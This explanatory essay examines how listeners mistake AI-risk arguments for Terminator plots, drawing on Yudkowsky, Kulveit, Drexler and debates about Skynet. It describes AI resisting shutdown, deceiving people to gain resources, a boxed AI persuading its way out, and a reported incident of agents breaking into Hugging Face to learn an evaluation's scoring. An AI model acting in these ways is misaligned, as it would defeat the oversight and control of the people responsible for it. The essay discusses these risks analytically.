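# Rounding to the nearest cliché: hearing AI-risk arguments as Terminator stories

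## What does the complaint say, and where does it come from?

"Rounding to the nearest cliché" means mistaking an unfamiliar argument for the most similar familiar one and responding to that instead. The complaint comes from the rationalist community, which formed around the internet forum LessWrong and takes a close interest in errors of reasoning. The standard example is the argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic, which listeners hear as the plot of *The Terminator*.

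A speaker might say that a capable AI, given almost any goal, would have reason to stop people from switching it off, and a listener might reply that robots are not going to start hating people.

The listener may well be right about robots, but the speaker's claim rested on a premise about goals: a machine that is off cannot finish its task, so staying on helps with nearly any task. The listener replaced that premise with another, that the danger would come from machines turning hateful. The speaker had mentioned neither hatred nor robots. The listener could instead have challenged the speaker's actual argument, successfully or not, for instance by saying that engineers can build a system that accepts shutdown as readily as any other instruction, or that AI systems will not pursue goals persistently enough for the point to matter.

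Rounding 3.4 to 3 discards the 0.4, which does no harm unless the 0.4 mattered. In conversation, a listener rounds an argument by hearing it as one they already know and missing what the speaker added. A listener can do this whether or not the argument is sound, and whether or not they agree with it. Someone who answers "yes, killer robots frighten me too" has rounded just as much as the sceptic. The listener can also round in good faith, which is one difference from a straw man.

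### LessWrong and the AI-risk argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, launched LessWrong in February 2009. According to Asterisk's *Rat Traps*, the forum was a spin-off from Overcoming Bias, then a group blog about cognitive biases. Much of the forum's vocabulary comes from a series of essays by Yudkowsky that members call "the Sequences". He also founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The best-known person to complain about the *Terminator* comparison is therefore also a leading advocate of the argument that people compare to the film. This gives him a stake in the dispute, but it doesn't make his complaint wrong.

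The AI-risk argument holds that AI may become more powerful than people while pursuing goals they do not share, with catastrophic results. Its defenders give it in many versions. In outline it runs like this:

1. AI systems may come to exceed people in the abilities that bring power, such as planning, research and persuasion.
2. Such a system may pursue something other than what its makers or users want. This difference is *misalignment*. It can arise without any breakdown, because designers can ask for one thing, or train a system towards it, and get something slightly different.
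3. Very different goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and gaining resources, since these help with almost anything. This claim goes by the name of *instrumental convergence*.
4. A misaligned system with those aims would come into conflict with people, who may want to correct it, turn it off, or use the same resources.
5. If the system is also the more powerful side, people may lose that conflict and have no second try.

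The speaker in the exchange above was stating step 3. None of the steps mentions malice. The usual illustration is the "paperclip maximizer", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI told only to make paperclips consumes all the material on the planet to make more of them. The destruction is a side effect of pursuing some other goal. In *Domination*, an essay that takes a self-described contrarian view of AI risk, Butterick concludes that an AI "doesn't have to acquire evil sentience" to do this.

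Each step is open to dispute, and people have disputed them without rounding anything. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel is a good example. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, set out the version he attributed to Yudkowsky's institute, which then went by the name of the Singularity Institute. If someone builds an advanced general AI without a design that is provably friendly to people, there will probably be a "hard takeoff", meaning a very fast climb to abilities far beyond the human. The result will probably be a mind of one of the many possible kinds that do not fit human values closely enough to keep people happy, or to keep them around. Goertzel granted that the line of argument makes sense for anyone who accepts the premises, and then said that he did not accept them. Whatever one thinks of that verdict, it is a verdict on the argument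 the institute was making. (The five steps above do without a hard takeoff, so a critic who refutes that premise still has most of them to deal with.)

### Skynet

In the backstory of James Cameron's films *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), the United States hands control of its defences to Skynet, a military AI. Skynet becomes self-aware, and its frightened operators try to shut it down. Vice's *Terminator Got the AI Takeover Wrong* recounts that it responds with a pre-emptive nuclear strike, which the survivors call Judgment Day. The second film dates the strike to August 29, 1997. In the first, a soldier from the future briefly explains Skynet's motive, saying that the defence computers came to see all people as a threat, not only those on the enemy side.

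Little of this happens on screen. The plots pick up later, when machines are fighting a human resistance. Skynet sends an android back in time to kill the resistance leader's mother before his birth, and the resistance sends a fighter to protect her. In the second film, a more advanced android comes for the leader as a boy. His protector this time is an android of the same type as the first killer, reprogrammed to be good, and the boy and his mother set out to prevent Skynet's creation. Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* calls both films essentially time-travel action movies, but adds that they are also about how to design a superintelligent machine without accidentally causing a catastrophe. People disagree about how much of the AI-risk argument the films contain. But audiences mostly see a killer in human shape chasing people, and listeners picture this when someone mentions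 dangerous AI.

### Yudkowsky on the films, 2001 and 2007

Yudkowsky was writing about these films well before LessWrong existed. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), his book-length work on designing a safe and benevolent AI, has a passage that sorts screen portrayals of AI into accurate and inaccurate ones. He is fairly mild about the villains, remarking that the enemy AIs in the two *Terminator* films lack the personality to count as evil Hollywood AIs. He gives most of his attention to the good android in the second film. In the cinema version, it picks up human behaviour by spending time with humans. A longer version restores about twenty minutes of cut footage, in which the boy takes out the android's chip, flips a hardware switch that allows it to learn, and tells it to acquire human behaviour. Yudkowsky thought the cinema version was the better film but the longer version gave the better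 explanation, because in it the machine changes itself by following instructions instead of just becoming human. He was judging the films as descriptions of how an AI might work, and was not yet complaining about their effect on conversation.

That complaint appeared six years later, in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). Yudkowsky reports that when he tries to introduce the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time the first thing he hears is a question about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He is relying on memory and gives no tally, so the fraction deserves little weight. He calls the error generalising from fictional evidence, which means treating a story as if it were evidence about what will happen. Hardly anyone believes that the films are true, so he gives several reasons why they could still mislead people.

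Yudkowsky argues that storytellers and forecasters want different things. He borrows an observation from Bostrom that nobody makes films in which humankind suddenly goes extinct without warning. Such an end may be much more likely than human heroes defeating robot warriors, but it would be dull to watch. Yudkowsky thinks correcting for this bias towards entertainment would not be enough, because a story has no room for probabilities. A forecaster can say "I don't know" and assign probabilities to several outcomes, while a novelist has to pick one. In his parody, a hero creeps through an alien spacecraft holding a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%, with the last 5% going to outcomes too minor to list. A story also has to include many details, each of which could turn out otherwise, and a short title makes them feel like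 a single idea.

The most mathematical part of the 2007 essay concerns where a question starts. One bit of evidence halves a field of equally likely possibilities, so picking one out of 2<sup>100</sup> (roughly a 1 followed by thirty zeros) takes 100 bits. The first 98 bits narrow the field to four candidates, and the last two pick one of them. Someone who opens by asking whether AIs will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, assumes that this very specific scenario deserves singling out, without having gathered any of the evidence needed to narrow the field to it. The figure of 100 is only illustrative, and the argument doesn't depend on it.

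Starting from a film also decides what the conversation will be about. *The Matrix* brings to mind robot armies and a long war, which raise the questions of who will win and who should. It leaves out that many different kinds of mind could be called "artificial intelligence", that the outcome may depend heavily on how things begin, and that something much cleverer than people would be hard to predict. Yudkowsky notes that journalists ask him whether the future will be like the film *2001* or like *A.I.*, but never tell him it will be like *2001*. He compares their question to asking whether the government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich. Choosing either answer to such a question means accepting that there are only two options.

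Yudkowsky accepts the obvious defence that nobody takes the films for prophecy. People who had seen *The Terminator* did not hide in fallout shelters on August 29, 1997. He thinks they instead treat the film as a historical precedent, as though its events had happened somewhere else. When he says "suppose we build a very smart AI", they ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the film were a report of a real war on Alpha Centauri. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic. People judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, and an invented example can come to mind as easily as a real one. He also draws on experiments in which a glimpse of a single word shifted people's judgements. That support is weaker than it looked in 2007, because researchers later failed to reproduce many of the best-known results of this kind, but the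 argument from precedent does not depend on them.

Yudkowsky had caught himself doing this too. In a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, somebody cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had the most advanced technology in a group of travellers but didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky objected indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware and was crippled, and only then noticed that he was arguing about the medical condition of a fictional character. The example showed only that Vinge had chosen to write him that way, for reasons that might have had nothing to do with forecasting.

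The essay is right that we can't infer "it is likely to happen" from "it happened in the film", but it may be too hard on fiction. A reader who knows many invented futures is probably less likely to mistake one of them for the only alternative to the present, and a story can show that a possibility is at least conceivable.

### From reasoning with stories to hearing arguments as stories

Generalising from fictional evidence and rounding to the nearest cliché are different errors, though they often occur together, as in the question about nuclear war in *The Terminator*. Someone who announces, unprompted, that AI will destroy humanity because Skynet did is reasoning from a story but hasn't misheard anyone. Another person might hear the AI-risk argument, decide that it is *The Terminator* again, and dismiss it because films are not evidence. This listener has followed Yudkowsky's advice not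 to draw conclusions from fiction, but has misheard the speaker, who never offered a film as evidence. Rounding doesn't require fiction. A listener might also hear the same argument as the old fear that machines will take everyone's jobs, or as a religious prophecy of the end of the world.

The 2007 essay touches on rounding. Yudkowsky writes that when someone mentions devices that link brains to computers, journalists think of the Borg, the cold half-machine people of *Star Trek*, and ask whether the future will contain them, not how anyone would know that such devices make people less kind. He also quotes George Orwell's warning that writers who let ready-made language replace their own thinking will blur or change their meaning. Both this warning and Yudkowsky's idea of cached thoughts, stored responses that people repeat without working them out again, are close to the later complaint.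 But the essay mainly criticizes a bad inference, and rounding happens earlier, when the listener decides what the speaker has said.

The first use of the exact phrase "rounding to the nearest cliché" has not been found, so there is no good reason to credit it to Yudkowsky or anyone else. The community's glossary, *LessWrong jargon*, has no entry for it, though it lists related terms such as "inferential distance", the number of steps between what a person already knows and the point a speaker is making. The missing entry proves little, because contributors to the glossary disagreed about what counted as jargon.

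In the more recent *Conceptual Rounding Errors*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit uses a similar metaphor for the way people merge overlapping but distinct ideas because keeping them apart takes mental effort. He guesses that only a minority of AI alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, hold coherent versions of all the field's overlapping ways of framing that problem. If he is right, expertise only partly prevents this rounding, and the people who complain about it presumably do some of it themselves.

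In *When Ideas Round to False*, Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology and AI, applies the word "rounding" to ideas as they spread through a society. He argues that complex ideas always lose their qualifications along the way, and that some simplified versions still push people's beliefs towards the truth, while others are false and catch on anyway. A false version may then replace the original or discredit it. On this account, a person can round the AI-risk argument without ever having heard it, because they have heard only the version with hateful robots, which they can reject for good reasons.

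## How does a new argument turn into an old one, and is that a straw man?

A listener can hear a careful statement of the AI-risk argument and still reply to the plot of The Terminator. The change probably takes four steps, and the listener notices none of them. First, the listener recognizes a cue, such as "AI" and "switch it off" in the same sentence. The cue brings back a stored idea, in this case Skynet and its frightened operators. Then whatever doesn't match that idea drops out, including the speaker's reason for expecting a machine to resist shutdown. Finally, the listener answers the stored idea by saying that machines don't hate anybody.

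Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect something like this in *Cached Thoughts* (2007). Most neurons fire 10 to 20 times a second, and the limit is about 200. This is the basis of the "hundred-step rule" in neurology, which says that any proposed mental operation must finish within about 100 sequential steps, although many steps can run in parallel. At 200 steps a second, that takes half a second. A programmer with hardware this slow would store the results of earlier calculations and look them up, which is called caching. Yudkowsky guesses that most human thinking consists of such lookups. But the brain could also work within the limit by doing many things in parallel, and we can't work out from firing rates how much of its work is lookup.

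Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story he retold from memory because he couldn't find it again. A know-it-all neighbour once told a man how to remove a chimney: knock out the fireplace, wait for the bricks to drop a level, knock those out, and repeat. Years later the man had a chimney to remove, remembered the method and used it, with bad results. Yudkowsky suspects that the man would have looked harder at the plan if he had thought of it himself. People tend to remember a conclusion without remembering how well anyone checked it.

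In another of his examples, people who would never harm a child respond to talk of human extinction by saying that maybe the human species doesn't deserve to survive. They have understood the topic but given a stock answer. So a cached thought need not involve rounding, and someone who has rounded may still work out a fresh and clever reply to the wrong argument. The two errors often occur together because people's stock answers are mostly to arguments they already know.

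### Experts do it too

Kulveit's 2025 essay on conceptual rounding errors has more to say about how the differences drop out. On his account, people have to compress what they hear, and sometimes they compress too far. His main example comes from his own field, where researchers have several overlapping ideas about what might go wrong inside an AI system:

- *Mesa-optimizers* are parts of a trained system that themselves search for ways to reach a goal. Training can produce them because finding an optimizer is often the easiest solution to a problem.
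- *Optimization demons* are optimizers that arise in any changing system under strong optimization pressure, whether or not anyone is training an AI.
- *Subagents* are distinct agent-like parts of one system, possibly with conflicting aims.
- *Inner alignment* has no clear meaning, in Kulveit's view. He would like it to cover the general problem of aligning an AI's internal structure.

A researcher who hears "subagents" as "mesa-optimizers" will look for an optimizer that emerged during training, and may overlook a system whose parts conflicted from the start or one that learned its inner conflicts from humans. Kulveit thinks that different ideas on the list were fashionable at different times, and that researchers rounded the others to whichever was prominent.

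It makes sense that expertise doesn't prevent this, since an expert knows more ideas to round to than a beginner does. But Kulveit doesn't quote any exchange in which it happened. One reader commented that the examples were unconvincing and that only one looked familiar, the habit of hearing any story about feedback loops as the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. Yudkowsky and Kulveit both argue from examples, not experiments, and nobody seems to have measured how often people round new arguments to old ones.

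### Drexler and the robots that stack atoms

Drexler's *When Ideas Round to False* describes the same loss on a larger scale and separates three failures. First, people may accept the false version as true. For instance, the claim that markets allocate resources efficiently under competition, with transparent prices and no costs falling on outsiders, becomes the slogan that markets optimize allocation, and people give the slogan the credibility of the original. Second, people may correctly see that the simplified version is false and reject the original along with it. The third failure is this rejection across a whole society, which Drexler calls the misfiring of gatekeepers. Experts debunk the false version so often that people no longer consider the true one.

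Drexler's main case is molecular manufacturing, which he has advocated since the 1980s. He proposed building products with atomic precision by using tiny machines to guide chemical reactions. The machines would constrain how molecules move and so determine which of them react, much as enzymes do in living cells. The popular press turned this into "building atom by atom", and then into robots with fingers that pick up single atoms and stack them like toy bricks. Chemists rejected the robots, rightly in Drexler's view, because atoms that form strong bonds can't be picked up and put down. In 2001 Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, attacked the idea in *Scientific American*, and Drexler protested in the same issue that Smalley had misdescribed it. Drexler adds that the chemists' objection was then misunderstood too, because people took it to mean that no tiny machine could build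 anything with atomic precision, which living cells do all the time.

Drexler is describing how his own work was received, and he chose the evidence. His idea failed to catch on, so he has an obvious motive for believing that the critics rejected a different one. He cites a 2006 review by a committee of the US National Academies, which found that the technical arguments "make use of accepted scientific knowledge" and that they showed the possibility of "as-yet unrealizable devices". The review supports his complaint that the proposal was more serious than the cartoon, but it doesn't show that anyone could build the devices, or that every chemist who dismissed them had the cartoon in mind.

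### Straw men and other named errors

A listener who rounds an argument to a cliché and a critic who builds a straw man can both say, "You think robots will come to hate us." Rounding is a fault in how the listener understands the argument, while a straw man is a fault in how the critic describes it. Asked what the speaker had said, someone who has rounded would sincerely repeat the wrong argument and may be glad to be corrected, whereas a critic who is distorting the argument on purpose already knows the correct version.

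The line between rounding an argument to a cliché and attacking a straw man is blurry, because many people also call a careless distortion a straw man. A critic who had the text but didn't read it properly has arguably done both. But people also round arguments they agree with, which isn't straw-manning because there is no opponent.

The noncentral fallacy leaves the argument intact. *The central fallacy* explains that the blogger Scott Alexander described it in 2012 as "the worst argument in the world". Someone commits it by condemning a member of a category for typical features that the member lacks. Alexander's example is the objection that Martin Luther King shouldn't have a statue because he was a criminal. The label is true, because King broke a law against peaceful protest, but people dislike criminals for greed and violence, and his offence involved neither. Calling the AI-risk argument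 "science fiction" can work the same way. Science fiction writers have used the argument, and a listener may understand every step of it and still dismiss it with a label that really applies to invented gadgets.

*Bucket Errors*, a LessWrong glossary entry, defines a bucket error as mentally treating several concepts as one, which a person can do without anyone else involved. The standard example is a child who has written "oshun" and refuses to believe she has misspelt it, because to her "I misspelt a word" and "I can't be a writer" are the same fact. Something similar could make an AI researcher want to round an AI-risk argument to a cliché. A commenter on a list of objections to the AI-risk argument suggested that researchers may hear "AI could be catastrophic" as "you are a bad person for working on it", and that the easiest escape is to dismiss the argument.

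| Error | What goes wrong | Does the person know? |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to the nearest cliché | The listener's understanding of the argument | No |
| Straw man | The critic's description of the argument | Often; a careless critic could have found out |
| Noncentral fallacy | The judgement that a true label brings with it | Sometimes; people also do it to themselves |
| Bucket error | The line between two questions in one's own mind | No, though they may feel reluctant to look |

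None of these boundaries has much science behind it. *Bucket Errors*, a handbook chapter from the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, acknowledges that no formal research supports the idea. It points instead to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on question substitution, in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. Rounding looks closely related, since one argument takes the place of another.

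### What steelmanning can repair

Steelmanning means building the strongest version of a position you disagree with so that you can answer it. It can help a person who has met only the weak version of an argument. For example, someone who knows the AI-risk argument from a newspaper column about killer robots could ask what an intelligent person might be worried about, and might arrive at misaligned goals on their own. Yudkowsky recommends steelmanning for roughly this purpose. *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, by the LessWrong writer Rob Bensinger, quotes a comment in which Yudkowsky describes it as what you do to avoid the equivalent of dismissing advanced AI "after reading a media argument".

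He also thinks it is a poor way to treat someone who is there to explain their own view. *In favor of steelmanning* says that the person building the steelman decides which version of an argument is strongest. They judge by their own background beliefs, so they are likely to end up with an argument they already found respectable. A listener trying to be charitable might turn the AI-risk argument into a warning that generals will trust faulty software, or that dictators will misuse AI. Both are reasonable worries, but the speaker was talking about a system that works as built and pursues the wrong thing. The listener has still rounded the argument to a familiar one, though a better one than the film's. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, complains that steelman versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views".

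Bensinger would mostly replace steelmanning with the Ideological Turing Test, which a person passes by stating the other side's view as persuasively as its own supporters can. *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* credits the name to the economist Bryan Caplan. The test catches rounding directly, because the supporters can say whether the summary matches their view.

But a commenter under Bensinger's post defended steelmanning, arguing that it is mainly useful for testing a claim, when whether the claim is true matters more than what its author really thinks. If a philosopher refutes a bad argument and ignores a good one next to it, readers still don't know whether to believe the conclusion. The same commenter had spent more than an hour arguing with a religious person about whether free will is compatible with a predictable world. Only at the end did the other person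 reveal that they had in a sense agreed all along, because they believed that God knows the future and people are still free. Trying early on to translate the argument into the other person's terms would have saved most of the hour.

Both sides seem right about different conversations. The damage comes from replacing the speaker's argument without saying so. A listener who asks "My own best version of this would be the following, is it yours?" gives the speaker a chance to say no. Yudkowsky advises being ready for that answer, because the exact argument may matter later.

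### In defence of rounding

Nobody can consider every argument from scratch. Kulveit agrees that a person who never rounded couldn't think about anything, and that hearing "good Southeast Asian fusion" as "Thai place" is harmless when you're choosing lunch. A commenter on his essay went further and suggested that rounding is useful because it groups together ideas that look different only to their authors. On this view, an author who doesn't want people to round an idea should define it precisely enough to show why they can't.

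That is a fair demand to make of authors, though sometimes nobody yet knows which differences matter. Another commenter gave the example of scurvy. The Royal Navy switched from Sicilian lemons to West Indian limes, believing that acid cured the disease and that limes had more of it. Limes contain much less vitamin C, and scurvy came back. The commenter warned that the full history was more complicated, but treating the two fruits as one remedy was clearly part of the problem.

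Sometimes a listener correctly recognizes an old idea but misses what is new about how it is used. One economist commenting on the essay recalled that John von Neumann supposedly dismissed John Nash's work in game theory as trivial, just a fixed-point theorem. Nash did use a fixed-point theorem, but he found an important new use for it.

Quick filters are easiest to justify for a busy person outside the debate. Krueger's *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* collects eight rules of thumb that would lead a sensible machine-learning researcher to ignore the argument for existential risk ("x-risk") from AI: only outsiders voice the worry; people who predicted doom from earlier technologies were usually wrong; nobody offers a concrete account of how the catastrophe would happen; the idea comes from science fiction; no test could falsify it; it is too extreme; it doesn't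 match the researcher's own experience of AI systems, which Krueger calls "dumb as doorknobs"; and it is too far off to study usefully.

Krueger wrote these from the viewpoint of someone who barely knows the argument, and considered many of them misunderstandings. A reader who identified as a senior AI safety researcher objected that some were deliberate straw men of sceptics. The writer of the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of safety research, posted an opinion under Krueger's original list, finding six of the eight compelling "even after knowing the arguments". The other two were the claims that only outsiders worry and that the idea comes from science fiction, which is the filter most closely tied to the film. The list also predates the current generation of AI systems, and its remarks about doorknobs and the distant future have lost most of their force. Like any cached thought, a filter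 that was sensible when someone adopted it can go out of date without their noticing.

A rule of thumb can justify not looking into an argument, but it can't justify claiming to have heard the argument and found it wrong. Krueger similarly thinks researchers shouldn't refuse to hear a well-made case from someone they respect, but doubts that they need to engage with a few headlines about Elon Musk. A commenter under *Cached Thoughts* suggested dividing up the work of rechecking stored conclusions. If 100 people each reconsider 10 conclusions, with no overlap, they cover 1,000. If one in a hundred needs changing, they have only 10 corrections to pass on. The figures are invented, and the scheme's weakness is that people may round the corrections to familiar ideas when they hear them.

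### Can a listener catch it?

Kulveit suggests several remedies: state how a new idea differs from the familiar one, expand compressed ideas again, remember cases where the two would give different predictions, or draw them. A commenter objected that these shouldn't work, because an idea you have rounded won't feel new, so you will never start listing its differences. The commenter proposed checking, whenever an idea seems familiar, whether it is the one you know.

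The objection succeeds against any remedy that begins with noticing something new. It is less damaging to Kulveit's default advice, which is to look harder when you feel "I know this, it's the old idea again." The commenter proposes nearly the same thing. The drawback of both proposals is that most things that feel familiar are familiar, and checking them all would use up the effort that rounding was useful for saving. Checking only when about to dismiss something would take less effort.

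A private check can also fail because the listener compares the stored idea with a memory of what the speaker said, and that memory may already have lost the differences. The listener can avoid this by asking the speaker, "So you think it would come to hate us?" The question takes a few seconds, and the speaker will say no.

### When the speaker uses the complaint to escape

A speaker who knows about rounding has a new way to avoid criticism, by saying "You're just thinking of *The Terminator*". Yudkowsky warned readers of *Cached Thoughts* that the next time they heard someone repeat a silly idea, they would think "cached thoughts" without checking whether the label was true. Bensinger describes a similar use of "you're being uncharitable", which lets someone whose conclusion has just been made to look absurd leave without producing the better version that the critic supposedly missed.

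In *The Fallacy Fallacy*, published in Persuasion, the philosopher Maarten Boudry recalls asking students to find fallacies in newspapers and political debates. The students began to see fallacies everywhere, labelled arguments they hadn't engaged with, and mostly got the labels wrong. Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci had already criticized the hope that a list of argument forms could separate good reasoning from bad in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious* (2015). Boudry objects that almost nobody commits a fallacy under a strict definition, and that a looser definition also covers sensible reasoning. For example, someone who eats wild mushrooms, feels sick half an hour later and blames the mushrooms is inferring a cause from the order of events, but is probably right.

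*Are Logical Fallacies Useful?* (2017) strongly disagrees with Boudry, defends the study of fallacies as a cornerstone of critical thinking, and accuses him of committing a couple of fallacies. Boudry's dilemma still applies to rounding. If "rounding" covers every comparison between a new argument and an old one, ordinary reasoning by analogy counts as a fallacy. If it covers only cases where the listener has swapped one premise for another, the speaker who alleges rounding has to name the premise.

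*Defending the non-central fallacy* argues that a critic who shows that an argument fits a fallacy's pattern must also show how this makes it unconvincing. The equivalent test for rounding is to restore the speaker's premises and see whether the objection still holds. "Machines don't hate" fails because the AI-risk argument doesn't depend on hatred. "Nobody would give a computer control of the nuclear weapons" partly holds. It addresses how an AI gains power in the film, but leaves open whether one could gain power through planning and persuasion. "Couldn't we just switch it off?" still holds fully, even if the listener has been picturing Skynet, because the AI-risk argument is partly about whether people could do so.

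The test only works if the speaker settles the premises before hearing the objection. Otherwise, the speaker can claim that any objection missed the argument. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out the argument before listing the gaps in it. It starts with the claim that any given superhuman AI system is likely to be "goal-directed". Its reasons include that such behaviour would be economically valuable and that training might produce it unintentionally. A critic who thinks useful AI systems won't have goals of that kind can dispute the claim directly, and a defender can't reply that the critic has confused the argument with a film plot.

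## Is the AI-risk argument really unlike The Terminator?

People who complain that listeners hear *The Terminator* assume that the film is a poor match for the AI-risk argument. Most of what happens on screen is, and the closest resemblance is in a few lines of dialogue about why Skynet attacked.

| Feature | In the first two films | In the AI-risk argument |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Skynet sees people as a threat | An AI resists people because they could stop it from reaching its goal, whatever that is |
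| Origin | The military builds an AI for defence and puts it in charge of the weapons | Developers build a capable AI that pursues something slightly different from what they wanted |
| Humanoid robots | On screen most of the time | Unnecessary |
| Time travel | Drives both plots | Absent |
| War | Long, and people can win it | People may lose, perhaps without a fight |
| Speed | Skynet becomes self-aware 25 days after going online | Defenders disagree; some expect days, others years |

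### Does Skynet hate people?

In March 2021, Matthew Yglesias interviewed the journalist Kelsey Piper about AI risk on *The Weeds*, a policy podcast. He played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked whether the danger was real. Piper replied that AI risk didn't look much like *The Terminator* and that science fiction had damaged work on the subject. If people imagine robots that "develop a deep loathing for humanity" and arrive with guns, she said, they will find the idea ridiculous. She thought the cigarette company Philip Morris was a better comparison.

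Yudkowsky had made a similar point to the writer and podcaster Sam Harris in *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), a transcript from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Harris called armies of malicious robots a "cartoon fear" that critics use as a straw man. Yudkowsky said that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. He added that nobody sensible on his side thinks computer chips will defy the laws of physics and spontaneously start wanting to hurt people.

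Harris noted that newcomers also find it crazy to suppose that a machine would deceive anyone. Yudkowsky answered with instrumental convergence. Explorers who found an enormous machine full of superconductors on an alien planet could guess that something intelligent designed it, even without knowing what it was for, because energy efficiency helps with so many purposes. Deception also helps with many purposes. A conman who takes no pleasure in deceiving people will still do it for money, and an AI that wants only paperclips could work out that people give more resources to a machine they think is nice.

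Yudkowsky suspected that AI researchers who call this a Hollywood plot are imagining that somebody would have to teach the AI to deceive, which would take a great deal of work and which nobody sane would do. He was worried about a system that learns how people work and discovers for itself what makes them trust it. If he is right about these researchers, they have rounded his argument to the nearest cliché. AI agents have already behaved harmfully without hatred. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main motive seemed to be learning how an evaluation's scoring worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

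*AI Risk is like Terminator; Stop Saying it's Not* (2022), by the pseudonymous blogger skluug, starts from Piper's interview. Skluug agrees that hatred is not the worry, but points out that Skynet doesn't hate anybody either. It attacks to preserve itself, so on this reading the film is a story about instrumental convergence. Critics may be thinking of *The Matrix*, where an AI makes an impassioned speech comparing humanity to a plague. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001*, is closer to Skynet. It turns on the crew because they discuss shutting it down, which it thinks would jeopardize the mission.

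Some people who rejected the comparison had, in effect, rounded the film to a cliché. In a Vox article arguing that an AI disaster won't look like *The Terminator*, Dylan Matthews wrote as though a company had built Skynet to slaughter anyone in its way. After skluug pointed out the mistake, Matthews admitted he hadn't seen the film in a while. Another reader, Aryeh Englander, had repeated the usual complaints about Skynet without really knowing what Skynet was about. He then watched the second film and was embarrassed to find that it wasn't far from what AI safety researchers worry about.

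Neither film explains why Skynet wants to survive. Yglesias offers an explanation in his newsletter, Slow Boring. In the first film, he suggests, the military has told Skynet to eliminate threats, and it concludes that all humans are threats. In the second, people really are a threat to it, and it can't achieve its goals if it is dead. A viewer could just as easily conclude that machines acquire a survival instinct when they become self-aware, which the AI-risk argument does not claim. If that were so, engineers could avoid the problem by building machines that never become self-aware, but that wouldn't help with a machine that resists shutdown because it has a task to finish.

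Some critics make a similar substitution with the word "want". An article in Scientific American objects that an AI which "wants" to turn the world into paperclips must have emotions, and quotes the science writer Michael Chorost, who says such an AI would face rewards and punishments, including punishments from us. But in the AI-risk argument, a system "wants" an outcome if it reliably acts to cause it, much as a chess program wants to win. Chorost's point about punishment doesn't depend on emotions and deserves an answer, though it assumes people would still be powerful enough to punish the AI.

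### Androids, armies and speed

Yglesias defends comparing AI risk to Skynet, but not to the androids. He accepts that most people remember the films for Arnold Schwarzenegger's fights. If they hear that the AI-risk argument is about a strong android with a shotgun, he writes, they will understandably think the speaker is an idiot. He also criticizes a BBC article for trying to reassure readers that AI systems were a long way from controlling a body, because Skynet did its damage by launching missiles, which a computer can do without one.

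Commenters pressed skluug on the same point. One said the film teaches people that the danger is concentrated in androids, and another said the films spend three hours undermining the message for every ten minutes they devote to it. In a follow-up, skluug called this the most glaring hole in the original post and agreed that the image likely to stick is a humanoid robot trampling human skulls, when ideally it would be researchers working on a technical problem. But skluug wasn't very troubled by this, because people can easily picture an android takeover, even though it's unlikely, and may remember nothing from "no, not like *The Terminator*".

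In the Cold Takes post *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Karnofsky argues that AIs could be dangerous without android bodies. He asks readers to imagine a large and rapidly growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and therefore about a comparable number of AIs, even if each AI were no cleverer than a person.

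The war is probably the film's worst distortion. People and machines fight on roughly equal terms, and Skynet never does anything particularly clever, presumably because the story needs humans to have a chance. skluug thinks "worse than Terminator" is the right description here. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, agree. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and "We'd Lose" is the first heading in its online *Resources for Chapter 6*.

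Skynet also attacks openly. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson said that he would simply unplug a dangerous AI or shoot it. Yudkowsky told Harris that Tyson should imagine being the one in the box, and cleverer than the person with the gun. In that position, Tyson probably wouldn't begin by demanding money and an internet connection. Years earlier, Yudkowsky had played a boxed AI in online chats with two people who were sure they would never let one out, and both let him out. He has kept the conversations secret, on the grounds that nobody could foresee a real AI's methods either. Two games with no public transcripts are weak evidence about AI, but they suggest that people can be too confident about resisting persuasion.

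Defenders of the AI-risk argument disagree about how quickly AI would become more capable. Skynet is fairly close to the older picture associated with Yudkowsky and Bostrom, in which one system suddenly becomes far more capable than everyone else. By 2018 Yudkowsky thought an AI might become dangerous with much less self-improvement than he had once expected. His example was AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at board games without redesigning itself.

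Other researchers expect something more gradual, but their scenarios aren't always less like the film. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described one in which AI systems seek influence until society breaks down. Matthews took "influence" to mean persuading people. Christiano replied that he meant influence over resources in general, that "controls the military" was a central example, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator".

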